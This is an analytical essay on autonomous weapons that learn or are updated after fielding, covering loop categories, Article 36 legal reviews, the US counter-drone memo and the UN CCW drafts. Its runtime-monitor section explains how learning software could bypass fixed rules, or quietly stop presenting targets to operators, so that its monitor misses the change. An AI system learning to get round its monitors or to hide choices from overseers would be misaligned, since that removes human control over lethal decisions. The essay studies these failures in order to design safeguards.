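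A weapon's own choices can also distort what it learns from operators. Suppose the invented munition learns from past decisions which vehicles to stop boxing. Operators accept a particular kind of lorry 60% of the time, because it is often but not always military, and a munition stops boxing that kind if operators refuse the first three it shows them. If the decisions are independent, the chance of this is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so about 64 munitions in a batch of 1,000 would stop boxing the lorry by chance. They would never start again, because operators can't accept a lorry they aren't shown. The approval records might still look better than before, since these munitions no longer make a proposal that operators often refused.

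No public evidence shows that any fielded weapon changes its choice of targets by learning in this way. Public accounts of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, describe developers retraining its networks on larger datasets. Mushtra-E would come closest if a unit let it retrain and reload drones without human approval, but there is no evidence that any unit has. Armies have reasons to keep such a system secret, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

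A limited kind of adaptation may already be common. Target-lock software needs a picture of the target, and some trackers update that picture as the drone approaches so that they can follow a vehicle as its apparent size and angle change. If a little of the background gets into each new picture, the tracker may end up following the background. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The cause isn't clear from the footage, but such an error would look like this. The adaptation lasts only seconds and is lost when the drone is destroyed, so it raises few of the problems of a weapon that learns for months.

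### A monitor that doesn't learn

Engineers can limit what learning software can make a weapon do by putting a separate program, called a runtime monitor, between the software and the controls. The monitor checks each action the software proposes against fixed rules. If the rules allow the action, the monitor passes it on. Otherwise it blocks the action and makes the weapon do something safe, such as circling or flying home. The learning software must not be able to alter the monitor, or it could learn to bypass the rules.

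The X-62A uses a similar arrangement. Its test software runs alongside the original flight computer instead of replacing it, and the aircraft can disengage the test system if it detects unsafe commands, according to Calspan, which works on the system. An official in the 2022 tests called the safety trip system key to testing autonomy quickly. Engineers could try an unproven agent because the safety system limited the effects of its mistakes. Kohler's record of no interventions covers only the pilots, so it doesn't show how often the aircraft's automatic protection intervened.

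For a weapon, the monitor could enforce the human's role directly. A rule for the hypothetical munition might forbid any dive unless the operator has approved the specific target vehicle within the last ten seconds. The munition would then still need a person's approval for each attack, however much learning changed the way it recognises vehicles. The rule could also forbid attacks outside a boundary on the map. Testers could examine a few fixed rules far more thoroughly than a network that changes every day.

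But a monitor checks only the actions a weapon attempts. It won't detect that the munition has stopped showing lorries to the operator, because failing to draw a box breaks no rule. Monitors are also poor at enforcing rules that depend on something hard to measure. A monitor can enforce a rule about position if it has a reliable position reading, but to enforce a rule against attacking tractors it has to recognise a tractor. If engineers had a fixed program that could always do that, they would have little need for the learning one.

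A second recognition program, frozen while the munition's own program is updated, may still help by checking the targets the munition proposes. Suppose five of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, and the second program independently catches four of them, so only one gets through. If engineers trained both programs on the same pictures, however, the two may make the same mistakes, and the second would catch fewer. It would also block some good targets, and impatient users might ask for an update that makes it less strict. Officials should review a change to the second program much more closely than an ordinary retraining of the munition's own, since the second program may be all that keeps a person in the loop.

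### A wider search pattern

An update can weaken the operator's choice without changing target recognition or operator approval. Suppose an operator picks a lorry on reconnaissance video and launches a homing munition at its last known position. On arrival, the munition searches an area of *A* square kilometres and attacks a lorry that matches a stored profile. Ukrainian drones can work in a similar way. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area, where it searches for and identifies the target independently.

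As with a missile's acquisition basket, the chance that no other matching lorry is in the area is e^(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the average number of such lorries per square kilometre and *A* is the area searched in square kilometres. In this example, *D* is 1, the original software searches 0.05 square kilometres, and an update widens this to 0.5.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
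| Search area | 0.05 km² | 0.5 km² |
| Radius, if the area is a circle | 126 m | 399 m |
| Chance that no other lorry is in view | 95% | 61% |
| Chance of attacking the wrong lorry, if the munition picks one at random | 2.5% | 21% |

The update has a good purpose, because the munition is now far more likely to find a lorry that has driven off since the operator last saw it. A lorry moving at 30 km/h leaves the smaller circle in about 15 seconds but takes 48 seconds to leave the larger one. However, the munition is also about eight times as likely to hit someone else's lorry.

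The calculation assumes that the chosen lorry is still in the area, and that the munition detects every lorry there but can't distinguish the chosen one from the others. It also assumes that the lorries are scattered independently. Lorries often travel in convoys, and if the operator picked one from a convoy, even the smaller circle would probably contain several. But in a quiet sector with a tenth as many lorries, the chosen lorry would again be the only one in the wider search area about 95% of the time.

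The operator does the same thing before and after the update, and intends to hit one lorry. But even before the update, the munition could attack a lorry that nobody had chosen, so the label "in the loop" was always an approximation. It was a fair one when the chosen lorry had a 95% chance of being alone in the search area, but it is doubtful at 61%. If the search area *A* grew to 5 square kilometres, the chance would fall below 1%, and the operator would be choosing an area and a type of target, as with a Harpy. US policy allows careful tactics to support the semi-autonomous label for missiles that lock on after launch, but tactics for the old search area may not suit the new one.

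Engineers could fix this without shrinking the area by having the munition send back a picture and wait for approval before it dives. That would put a person back in the loop however far the munition had searched. Jamming may make this impossible, though, and jamming is often why the army wanted a homing munition.

### Which changes cross a category line

A change moves a weapon between categories if it alters whether a person must choose the target, or whether a person can stop an attack on a target the weapon chose. A change in accuracy, range or speed alone does not move it. The table applies this test to the changes described here.

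| Change | What the operator decides afterwards | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Adding target lock to an FPV drone | Which vehicle to attack | Still in the loop |
| Retraining software that only proposes targets | Which proposals to accept | Still in the loop |
| Giving a Molniya object recognition | Where to send it | Out of the loop, unless it can attack only the chosen site |
| Removing the V2U's modem | Where to send it | From on to out of the loop, if someone could previously stop it |
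| Learning to hide some vehicles from the operator | Which of the remaining vehicles to attack | Still in the loop |
| Widening a homing munition's search | Which vehicle they hope to hit | From in to out of the loop by degrees |

Changes within a category can matter just as much as changes from one category to another. If a drone already picks its own targets without supervision, retraining cannot further reduce the human's part in choosing a particular target. But its developers could train it to attack propane tanks as well as armoured vehicles without changing its category.

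## When does a changed weapon need a new legal review?

Retraining a drone to attack propane tanks raises a legal question even if the drone's category stays the same, because many propane tanks are civilian property. A legal weapons review is a state's assessment of whether it could use a new or modified weapon lawfully. The main treaty rule on these reviews, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, applies to "new" weapons but doesn't define how much an old weapon must change to count as new.

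### Who has to review weapons, and who does

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would break the protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the state, "in some or all circumstances". A method is a way of fighting, so the article covers how forces use a weapon as well as the weapon itself.

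*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006), written for the ICRC, describes the aim of legal review as preventive. States should keep weapons that would always be unlawful out of their arsenals, and restrict the use of those that would be unlawful in some circumstances. Reviewers have to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Each state chooses its own review procedure. Other parties can ask about the procedure, but the state doesn't have to disclose its findings.

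Few states are known to conduct reviews. By 2006, six had shared their procedures with the ICRC, and France and the United Kingdom had said that they conducted reviews. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) described nine national procedures, based on a questionnaire to governments. Together, the ICRC and SIPRI publications name eleven states. Neither surveyed every state, so the true number is probably higher, but even three times as many would be less than a fifth of the protocol's more than 170 parties.

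The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but it has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Lawand thinks the duty arguably binds every state, since a government that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which ones are illegal. But two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, write in their Lieber Institute article that lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. They still think other commitments, such as the duty not to use unlawful weapons, imply a responsibility to assess new ones.

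American reviewers check whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law prohibits. If the weapon passes, they look for legal restrictions on its use. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, questions about targeting generally don't settle whether a weapon is lawful, because the answers depend on the facts of a particular attack. This approach works well for a rifle but less well for an autonomous weapon, which does some of the targeting itself.

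### How "new" came to include "modified"

Lawand lists several kinds of weapon that a state should treat as new. These include a weapon the state is buying for the first time, even if it is decades old, an existing weapon modified "in a way that alters its function", and a weapon that "has already passed a legal review but that is subsequently modified". The last description doesn't specify how large the modification must be, so taken literally, it would require a new review after any change, even repainting.

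The ICRC stated the rule more narrowly in 2026, writing that states must conduct a new review if a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. For autonomous weapons, this includes changes from machine learning that affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. National rules differ on how large a change must be to require a new review.

| Whose rule | Changes that call for a review |
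|---|---|
| Germany | Significant modifications |
| Sweden | Planned modifications of any weapon |
| Switzerland | Modifications that alter performance or intended use |
| United Kingdom | Any change in use or capability |
| US Army | Modifications that substantially change intended use or anticipated effects |

The British rule comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, which also requires reviews of data links, target acquisition equipment and software that processes target data, as well as the part that explodes. When British lawyers decide that something doesn't need a review, they write a "non-review" to record the decision. This is useful for a weapon with frequent updates, because someone can later find out who decided that a change didn't need a review and why.

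The U.S. Army's rule is in Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019). According to McKee and Colclough, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and the Army's National Security Law Division must conduct a new review. A separate Pentagon directive omits the word "substantially" and requires a review of all "new or modified" weapons, so an update might require a review under the directive without invalidating the Army's original opinion.

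The retrained recognition model described earlier finds more of the disguised tanks but also mistakes more farm vehicles for tanks. Its capability has clearly changed, so British lawyers would have to look at it. The army still intends to use it to attack tanks, so under the American rule the need for a new review depends on whether the extra mistakes substantially change the effects the army should expect.

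Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, calls the threshold for a new review one of the open questions in the field. It sells legal advice to weapons developers and so has a reason to stress the uncertainty, but the differences between national rules support its claim. It also predicts that the single review at adoption will be replaced by repeated reviews that keep pace with software releases. Developers who record exactly what each release changes would then have an advantage, because reviewers could concentrate on those changes.

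A state may also need to review an unmodified weapon again. Lawand calls for a new review when evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects in operation, even after the state has bought it. Belgium and Norway have similar rules. The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 would have been evidence of this kind.

Operators' habits could also make a new review necessary. Reviewers have to assess a weapon's normal use, and if an army knows that most crews approve every target within a second, hurried approval has become the normal use. That holds even if the army argues that these crews are misusing the weapon and that reviewers don't have to foresee misuse.

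### Why learning weapons are hard to review

In situ learning makes legal review harder. A reviewer following the plain words of Article 36 would have to anticipate, before fielding, everything the weapon might encounter, how each encounter might change it, and whether the changed weapon would still be lawful. An autonomous weapon's response to a battlefield is hard to predict even without learning. Learning multiplies the possible sequences of events and responses, so exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

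The reviewer also needs a standard for the machine to meet. When software helps to decide whether something is a lawful target, the review has to cover targeting law, whose standard is unclear even for people. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia spoke of "reasonable belief", while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". It isn't clear what "reasonable belief" would mean for a program. Some lawyers would accept a machine that does as well as a trained operator, and others would let the required reliability depend on how serious a failure would be. Whichever standard the state picks, the weapon has to keep meeting it as it learns.

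Reviewers may also be unable to obtain all the relevant technical information about a weapon, as they normally assume they can. Even the developers of some of the most capable learning software can't explain in detail how it reaches a particular decision. A simpler program might be easier to explain but worse at recognising targets, so the reviewer's needs can conflict with the army's.

In *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in general. He argues that the traditional review is insufficient because it doesn't examine the rules on the use of force in detail. He proposes an extra "functional review" of the weapon's targeting functions, and a governance stage that monitors whether the weapon remains lawful while in service.

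### Reviewing what the weapon could become

Many lawyers now favour periodic reviews after fielding. Vestner and Rossi, for example, favour certifying a learning weapon for a limited set of scenarios and then evaluating it continuously during use. Relying on later reviews conflicts with the timing in Article 36, which requires review during the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon. W. Hays Parks, a lawyer who worked on the US Army's review programme, stressed that the duty is forward-looking. If a weapon learns something in March and lawyers examine it in June, it may have attacked people for three months in a way that nobody had reviewed.

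Periodic reviews can still satisfy Article 36 if each one looks ahead to the next. Reviewers must assess the weapon's present behaviour and every behaviour it could reasonably adopt before they see it again. Let *R* be the set of all these behaviours, and let *L* be the set of behaviours that would be lawful in the expected conditions of use. The condition is then

*R* ⊆ *L*

at every review, including the one before fielding. An audit that checks only whether the weapon's present behaviour belongs to *L* is not enough.

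For example, suppose a munition attacks a vehicle if its software gives the vehicle a match score of at least 0.90, and learning can lower this threshold by at most 0.01 a day. Reviewers conclude that any threshold of 0.80 or more would be lawful in open desert. They can then wait up to ten days before the next review. If they wait 30 days, the threshold could fall to 0.60. The condition then fails even if the threshold actually falls only to 0.88, because the army has fielded a weapon that could have become unlawful between reviews.

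The lawful set also depends on where the army uses the munition. If use on farmland requires a threshold of at least 0.85, the longest safe interval drops to five days, even though the software learns no faster.

The state can meet the condition by reviewing the weapon more often or by limiting what it can learn. A runtime monitor, the separate program described earlier, could block any attack on a vehicle that scores below 0.85. The threshold could then drift for months without the drift itself making the munition unlawful. In 2018 the Office of the Secretary of Defense proposed building such limits into the most demanding adaptive systems early in development. This example is unrealistically easy, however, because only one number changes and engineers know how fast. A neural network may have millions of internal settings, with no simple relationship between what it learns in a day and the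 worst thing the weapon might do next.

Reviewers therefore can't be certain, and the law presumably doesn't require them to be. But small risks add up in a large force. Suppose each munition has a 0.1% chance of learning to do something unlawful before the next review, and 1,000 munitions learn independently. The chance that at least one learns to do something unlawful is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Reviewers might also have to examine each munition separately, since each will have learned under different conditions, and they would need access to the munitions during a war.

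If the ICRC is right that weapons which learn unpredictably are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, many of them would fail even their first legal review. Its view is convincing for a weapon whose learning has no known limits, but less so for a munition whose match threshold can't fall below a fixed minimum, because users can predict the limits of its behaviour even if they can't predict the exact threshold on a given day.

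The ICRC's advice to commanders is similar in form to the condition on reviewers. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, so every possible strike must be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

### Getting better or getting looser

A weapon needs a new legal review when it learns something that increases the risk to civilians or changes the kind of risk they face. This counts as a modification, and lawyers should review it before the weapon acts on it. They would have to check whether the state is still taking all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. Learning is mere optimisation, and needs no new review, if the weapon pursues the same goal more efficiently without raising the risk of unlawful behaviour, as when a gun learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving lorry.

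A change can do harm even if the weapon's goal stays the same. Suppose the gun learns that lorries are easiest to hit when they slow down beside a market. Its goal is still to hit lorries, and it hits more of them, but it now fires near more civilians. Reviewers could prevent this by prohibiting any learned change that makes the gun attack closer to civilians than the original reviewers assumed, even if it then hits fewer lorries.

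It is sensible to draw the line at learned changes that increase the risk to civilians, though this may not save reviewers much work. Someone has to assess that risk to find out whether it has increased, and that assessment is a large part of a legal review. Engineers can automate the check for a measurable limit, such as a distance from known buildings, but not for a limit like "no more dangerous to civilians".

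The weapons lawyer William Boothby sees no legal or ethical objection to a weapon that learns to detect civilians and civilian objects more reliably, but he considers a weapon unacceptable if it can learn to loosen limits that its makers set to reflect targeting law. For weapons between these two cases, he wants tests to establish how the learning is limited and whether all its possible results would comply with the law.

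Boothby's asymmetry suggests a simple design, in which software may tighten a limit by itself but needs human approval to relax one. A weapon built this way might gradually become useless, since every false alarm would make it more cautious and it couldn't reverse the change without approval. That loss of usefulness wouldn't make the weapon unlawful.

A single change can also go in both directions. In this invented example, a munition's software learns to recognise ambulances better and tractors worse.

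| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances mistaken for targets | 2% | 0.2% |
| Tractors mistaken for targets | 1% | 2.5% |
| Expected mistakes among 1 ambulance and 50 tractors | 0.52 | 1.25 |

Testing the munition only on ambulances would show a tenfold improvement, but in farming country it would make more than twice as many mistakes as before. For this reason, much learning probably belongs in Boothby's middle group, and reviewers can't identify such learning by asking whether the weapon got better at sparing one kind of civilian object.

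### Tyres on tanks

Time is short even when people make the changes. Lawyers and technical experts at a symposium in May 2025 discussed the scenario of the tanks disguised with tyres, in which engineers might have only hours to update the software. The Army sends substantial changes to one central office, and McKee and Colclough worry that this office is a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front.

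Lawyers should certainly review an update like this before soldiers use it, even though it can look too minor to need them because the tanks were lawful targets before they had tyres on them. The engineers only wanted to find more tanks, but retraining also affects what else the software recognises. If a weapon attacked everything that the retrained model classified as a tank, more than half of its attacks would be mistakes.

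One of the three remedies McKee and Colclough suggest is a streamlined board in the central office that puts critical cases first, perhaps using AI to screen cases. This keeps experienced reviewers in charge, and every review still happens before the weapon is used. However, the board mostly changes the order in which cases are reviewed. If the office receives 30 cases a week and can finish ten, the backlog grows by 20 a week regardless of the order. Screening would help only if it removed many cases that don't need a full review.

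Another remedy is to let legal advisers in the units conduct preliminary reviews and have more senior lawyers give final approval later. These advisers could respond within hours. But if soldiers use the update before final approval, only the preliminary review can prevent an unlawful attack during that time. The adviser may have little technical help and works alongside the commander who wants the update. British reviewers, by contrast, work outside the chains of command of the army, navy and air force, and two lawyers sign each review.

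Under the remaining proposal, headquarters would review a base system, and lawyers in the theatre of operations would review later changes to it. This fits the preventive purpose best if headquarters specifies in the first review which changes are acceptable. For example, it might allow engineers to retrain the software to recognise the same kinds of military vehicle, provided that the software mistakes no more than 2% of farm vehicles for targets. The theatre lawyers would only have to check whether an update stays within those limits. The retrained model mistakes 5% of farm vehicles for targets, so it would go back to the engineers or on to a full review.

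Testers could carry out such a check quickly. If the software makes no mistakes on 150 well-chosen pictures of farm vehicles, they can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 2%. The test should include lorries loaded with tyres, because software recently trained on hundreds of pictures of tanks with tyres on them may have learned to treat tyres as a sign of a tank.

McKee and Colclough also want the Army to decide when retraining needs a new review. This seems more urgent than reorganising the lawyers, because engineers who don't know which changes need review will submit either all of them or none.

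Other countries have procedures for urgent cases. The UK Ministry of Defence allows its lawyers to review urgent battlefield changes orally and follow up with full written advice. In Belgium, legal advisers can assess a weapon if the review commission cannot meet in time, and the Netherlands and New Zealand have fast-track procedures. An oral review is still preventive if it happens before the changed weapon is used, but lawyers who have only heard a description of an update rely heavily on whoever described it.

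### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

The United States has since sped up legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. Hegseth's memo of September 28, 2026, calls for lawyers to complete required reviews "generally within 10 days" after they receive the necessary information, according to a Pentagon press release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services must also share completed reviews. ExecutiveGov reports that equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not undergo an extensive review.

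Ten days is far too long for the tyres scenario. It seems ample for a jammer that resembles one the lawyers have already approved. For a gun with new software that picks its own targets, it may be enough only if testers have done most of their work beforehand. The ten days begin only when the lawyers have the "necessary information", so much depends on what that term covers. In principle, a reviewer can still get good test results by insisting on them before the ten days begin.

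The memo, however, puts pressure on officials to approve requests quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials who review or approve requests must treat delays as operational risks. Anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone system must document the reasons and send them to the task force that leads the work. Treating delay as a risk is reasonable when drones are flying over military bases. But the summaries mention no equivalent duty to explain an approval, so an official who denies a request has more paperwork than one who approves it. The press release does say that the memo authorises no violations of law.

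The memo bars repeating a safety review without a material change when the system, configuration and use are the same. If "configuration" includes the software version, every update creates a new configuration, and the bar doesn't apply. If it means only the hardware, the bar also covers software updates, unless someone shows that an update is material and creates a new risk.

The memo doesn't apply this bar to legal reviews, but sharing them could have a similar effect. If the Navy receives the Army's finished review of a gun, it has little reason to do its own. That saves time if both services use the same version for the same job, but otherwise the Navy may rely on a legal opinion about a different weapon.

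Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on November 5. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of through a deputy general counsel. The new version also drops a line saying this deputy would help coordinate a "fielding review". The correction seems to concern which office handles the paperwork, and none of the reported changes alter the legal test.

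### Passing the review in a different category

A legal review determines whether a state could use a weapon lawfully, while the human-in-the-loop categories describe who chooses the target. A weapon can therefore change category and still pass a new review, or fail one without changing category. The table shows how this might work for changes to the invented munition.

| Change | Human's part | Likely result of the review |
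|---|---|---|
| It attacks without approval if the radio link fails | From in to out of the loop | Passes, perhaps only for areas without civilians |
| Its new warhead injures mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect | Still in the loop | Fails, because the law bans such weapons |
| An automatic mode now needs approval for each target | From out of to in the loop | Passes |

In the first case, the munition would pass American reviewers' three questions, even though it now kills without anyone's approval. Its warhead hasn't changed, it can distinguish military vehicles well enough in empty desert, and no treaty bans this class of weapon. The United States has a separate senior review for such weapons, but Article 36 doesn't require one.

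Whether a weapon's loop category has changed should be kept separate from whether the weapon is lawful. International law doesn't rank weapons by loop category, and a Phalanx that fires automatically at missiles over open sea is easier to defend than an unguided rocket that a person aims at a town. If reviewers rejected a weapon just because its operator had moved out of the loop, they would be enforcing a ban that states have not agreed to. A human in the loop doesn't guarantee a lawful attack either, since a person approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew.

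But sometimes a weapon is lawful only because of what its operator does. Suppose the retrained model proposes nine tanks and ten farm vehicles to an operator, who approves all the tanks and refuses nine of the farm vehicles. One of the ten attacks is a mistake. If an update removes the operator, ten of the 19 attacks are mistakes, even though the recognition software is identical. Reviewers who approved the first arrangement were relying on the operator's refusals, so the change of category has removed part of the basis for their opinion.

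The ICRC argues more generally that the operator matters because the rules on distinguishing civilians, weighing harm to them and taking precautions all presuppose human judgement about the particular situation. It also thinks the precautions rule may require forces to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if this is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. The updated munition could therefore pass its review and still be the wrong weapon for a particular attack if the older version, which waits for approval, is also available.

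So a weapon's ability to change category and still pass review is not a defect in Article 36. But a particular review is defective if the reviewers relied on the operator without saying so, because nobody will then know that removing the operator matters. Reviewers can easily miss this reliance when they use the American questions, which contain little about targeting. It would be harder to miss in Copeland's functional review, because reviewers would have to examine who or what carries out each targeting task.

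Reviewers could put the assumption on record by making it a condition of approval. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Netherlands has approved very few weapons without conditions, the conditions bind its armed forces, and an opinion can require another review after a certain period. Dutch reviewers could therefore approve the munition on condition that an operator examines and approves each vehicle, and review it again in a year. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, argues that reviews can help inform commanders how to use AI lawfully. A commander who has read the condition would know that the link-loss update breaks it, even if the engineers regard the update as a fix for jamming.

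## How do the UN talks and other states treat weapons that change?

Each state decides how much a weapon must change before its lawyers review it again. Diplomats in Geneva have sought common rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and their recent drafts cover both weapons that learn and weapons that engineers modify. None is binding, but the drafts show how much governments with very different armies can agree on.

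The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty's parties first arranged informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed. In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The elements are a starting point for a later agreement, which could be a treaty or something weaker.

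Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can block a text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, includes Pakistan's delegate recalling how a 2023 session ended. According to the delegate, delegations were still being asked at one or two in the morning what they could accept, and the group deleted almost everything.

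Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group's next attempt from 2024 to 2026 and kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. After 30 days of formal meetings over those three years, the group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

### A definition by capability

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, defines a lethal autonomous weapon by function, as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. The text calls this a "characterization" and leaves room to change it later. It doesn't mention a loop or have a separate class for weapons that a person supervises.

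The wording changed over the next nine months, but the three verbs stayed. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June version, which still covers technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". By September the key words were "is capable of". Just before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch said for the record that these words govern the whole definition. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a weapon's designed purpose and primary function don't matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms.

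The UN definition differs from US policy, which relies partly on intention. If a coding error let the invented munition attack without approval, the United States would probably still label it semi-autonomous, but under the UN definition it would be a lethal autonomous weapon until someone fixed the error.

Under a definition by capability, officials also wouldn't have to reclassify a weapon every time its crew switched modes. A Phalanx gun counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every shot, because it could fire without them. The version of the munition with a locked automatic mode would probably count from the day the army bought it, since unlocking the mode only lets a commander use a capability the weapon already had. But officials can't tell much from the classification about what a person does in a particular attack.

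The definition doesn't account for changes in operators' habits. If a weapon always waits for approval, an operator who approves within a second has still intervened, and the weapon stays outside the definition. Under the December text, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but only for weapons that meet the definition. The crews most likely to approve proposals without checking them are those whose weapons require approval, and many of those weapons fall outside the definition.

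### When a chosen target gets old

The drafters faced the same problem with guided missiles as the Pentagon had. Many missiles find their target after launch, and several governments didn't want the definition to cover every such missile, so the group added a sentence excluding weapons that engage a specific target or group of targets that people have picked.

In den Bosch explained that a "specific group" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exclusion doesn't apply if they name only a class of targets and the weapon selects among its members. A Harpy searching for any radar of a certain type is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon, as it is under US policy.

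Ireland thought the exclusion was a loophole. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil and Pakistan shared the concern, and Brazil proposed wording about the time and circumstances of the attack.

The Irish argument is a good one, and the problem grows quickly with delay. If an operator picks a column of tanks that can move at 30 km/h in any direction, two minutes later the column could be anywhere within a kilometre of where the operator saw it, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, or about 314 square kilometres. With a delay ten times as long, the munition may have to search a hundred times the area, with many more vehicles that it could mistake for the column.

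An update that only extends a munition's flight time could make it much more likely to attack something other than the group the operator picked. The munition might still stay outside the definition, because the operator would have picked a specific group.

### What the December text says about change

Three clauses in the December text deal most directly with change. Under one of them, states should ensure that a weapon can't make significant changes to its own mission parameters unless a person intervenes. The clause expressly covers changes that come from "real-time machine learning".

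The text doesn't define "mission parameters", but they presumably include the limits listed in another clause, such as the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. If so, the clause would bar a munition from learning to search a wider area or attack a new type of vehicle. But the munition could still learn to accept weaker evidence that a vehicle is a tank, which could be just as dangerous. The clause also restricts only changes the weapon makes without human intervention, so it doesn't cover engineers retraining the software, even if they do it carelessly.

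Another clause covers changes that engineers make. Under it, states should review any modification to weapons that would "have a significant impact on their target identification, selection, and engagement functions" or on the weapons' anticipated effects. This is more useful for autonomous weapons than a general rule about "new" weapons because it specifies which functions matter. It would clearly cover the retrained model that found more disguised tanks but also mistook more farm vehicles for tanks.

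However, the clause applies only to "existing" lethal autonomous weapons, and many important updates start with a weapon outside that category. If an update lets a semi-autonomous munition attack without approval, the text's general rule on legal reviews would cover the result only if a state treated it as a newly developed weapon. That is the sensible reading, but US policy is clearer because it explicitly requires senior review of such a modification.

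The most restrictive of the three clauses prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The prohibition applies whether the cause is learning, a bad update or an unfamiliar battlefield. The table shows how the December text would treat some changes to the invented munition.

| Change after fielding | Within the UN definition afterwards? | Consequence |
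|---|---|---|
| Engineers let it attack without approval | Yes, for the first time | The state should review it as a new autonomous weapon |
| Engineers then retrain its recognition software | Yes, as before | The state should review it if the effect on targeting is significant |
| It learns to search outside its assigned area | Yes, as before | The state should have made this impossible |
| It learns so much that nobody can anticipate its effects | Yes, as before | Its use is prohibited |
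| It always waits for approval, but operators stop looking | No | None under this text |

Change therefore puts the munition in the class in the first row, triggers a duty in the second and makes its use unacceptable in the fourth. Most of the duties are things that states "should" do, and the word "significant" leaves states plenty of discretion.

The December text is less specific about testing. It lists testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, among the measures that apply "throughout the entire life cycle" of a weapon. That implies some testing after fielding, but no clause requires a new test after an update or sets an interval between tests. The text also doesn't use the word "predictable", although a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

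### The fight over predictability

Predictability was back in the draft by the summer. According to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The draft also required traceability and explainability. In den Bosch then suggested removing "adequate" and requiring predictable effects as well as predictable operation, according to a United Nations transcript of the final session.

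The second suggestion matters because a weapon that operates predictably can still have unpredictable effects. If a munition dives on every lorry it finds, the commander can't predict its effects without also knowing which lorries will be there and who will be standing beside them.

Russia objected that nobody had explained what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how they would work in practice, and offered to help define them. Australia was more sympathetic but, according to another United Nations transcript, noted the difficulty of using terms that have "separate technical meanings". These are fair complaints about a text that armies might one day have to follow. The draft gave no figure, for example, for how much predictability is enough.

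Pakistan gave the best defence of the four terms by explaining why each is needed. People must determine beforehand that an attack will be lawful, which they can do only if they can predict what the weapon will do. The weapon must then be reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as predicted. If something goes wrong, investigators can hold someone accountable only if they can trace and explain what happened.

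The argument is especially strong for a weapon that changes. A commander's expectations come from tests, training and experience with earlier versions. If the weapon has since learned or received an update, even a careful commander may be judging it by how it used to behave.

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on September 3, with a day and a half of talks left. He said he had added an explanation of what the disputed concepts required. Chile noticed that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other concepts, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. This is a loss for investigators, but it may be realistic because neural networks are so hard to explain.

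### What else changed by September

Russia also wanted to delete the clause on reviewing modified weapons, arguing that it was unnecessary because the ordinary idea of a legal review already covered such cases. The ICRC's guide to legal reviews does treat a modified weapon as new. But national rules set different thresholds, and without an explicit clause, a government that wants to avoid a review can more easily say that its update didn't create a new weapon.

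Pakistan defended the clause, saying reviews of modifications mattered more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind of weapon. Peru's comments show that the clause was still in the September 3 draft. Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said that each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the report, as Türkiye reads it, gives it no new duty to review anything.

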